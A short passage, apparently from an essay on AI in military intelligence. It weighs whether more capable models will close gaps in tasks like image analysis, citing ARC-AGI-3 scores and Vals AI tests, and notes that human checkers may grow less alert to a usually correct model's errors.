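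Others expect more capable general models to solve the problem. According to Ramos, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and other defence figures believe that more data and computing power will close the remaining gaps. The rapid rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games during 2026 supports this view. *‘It’s Either a Panda or a Gibbon’* (Richbourg, 2018) argued that neural networks had little use outside pattern matching, which now looks far too pessimistic. Its warning that military secrecy would make training data scarce has held up better.

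Greater ability did not reliably make models more careful in the Vals AI tests. A more capable model could still help by detecting when a satellite image contradicts an old database. However, it could not identify who is in a pickup truck from a picture alone. If it was usually right, the people checking it might also become less likely to notice its mistakes.
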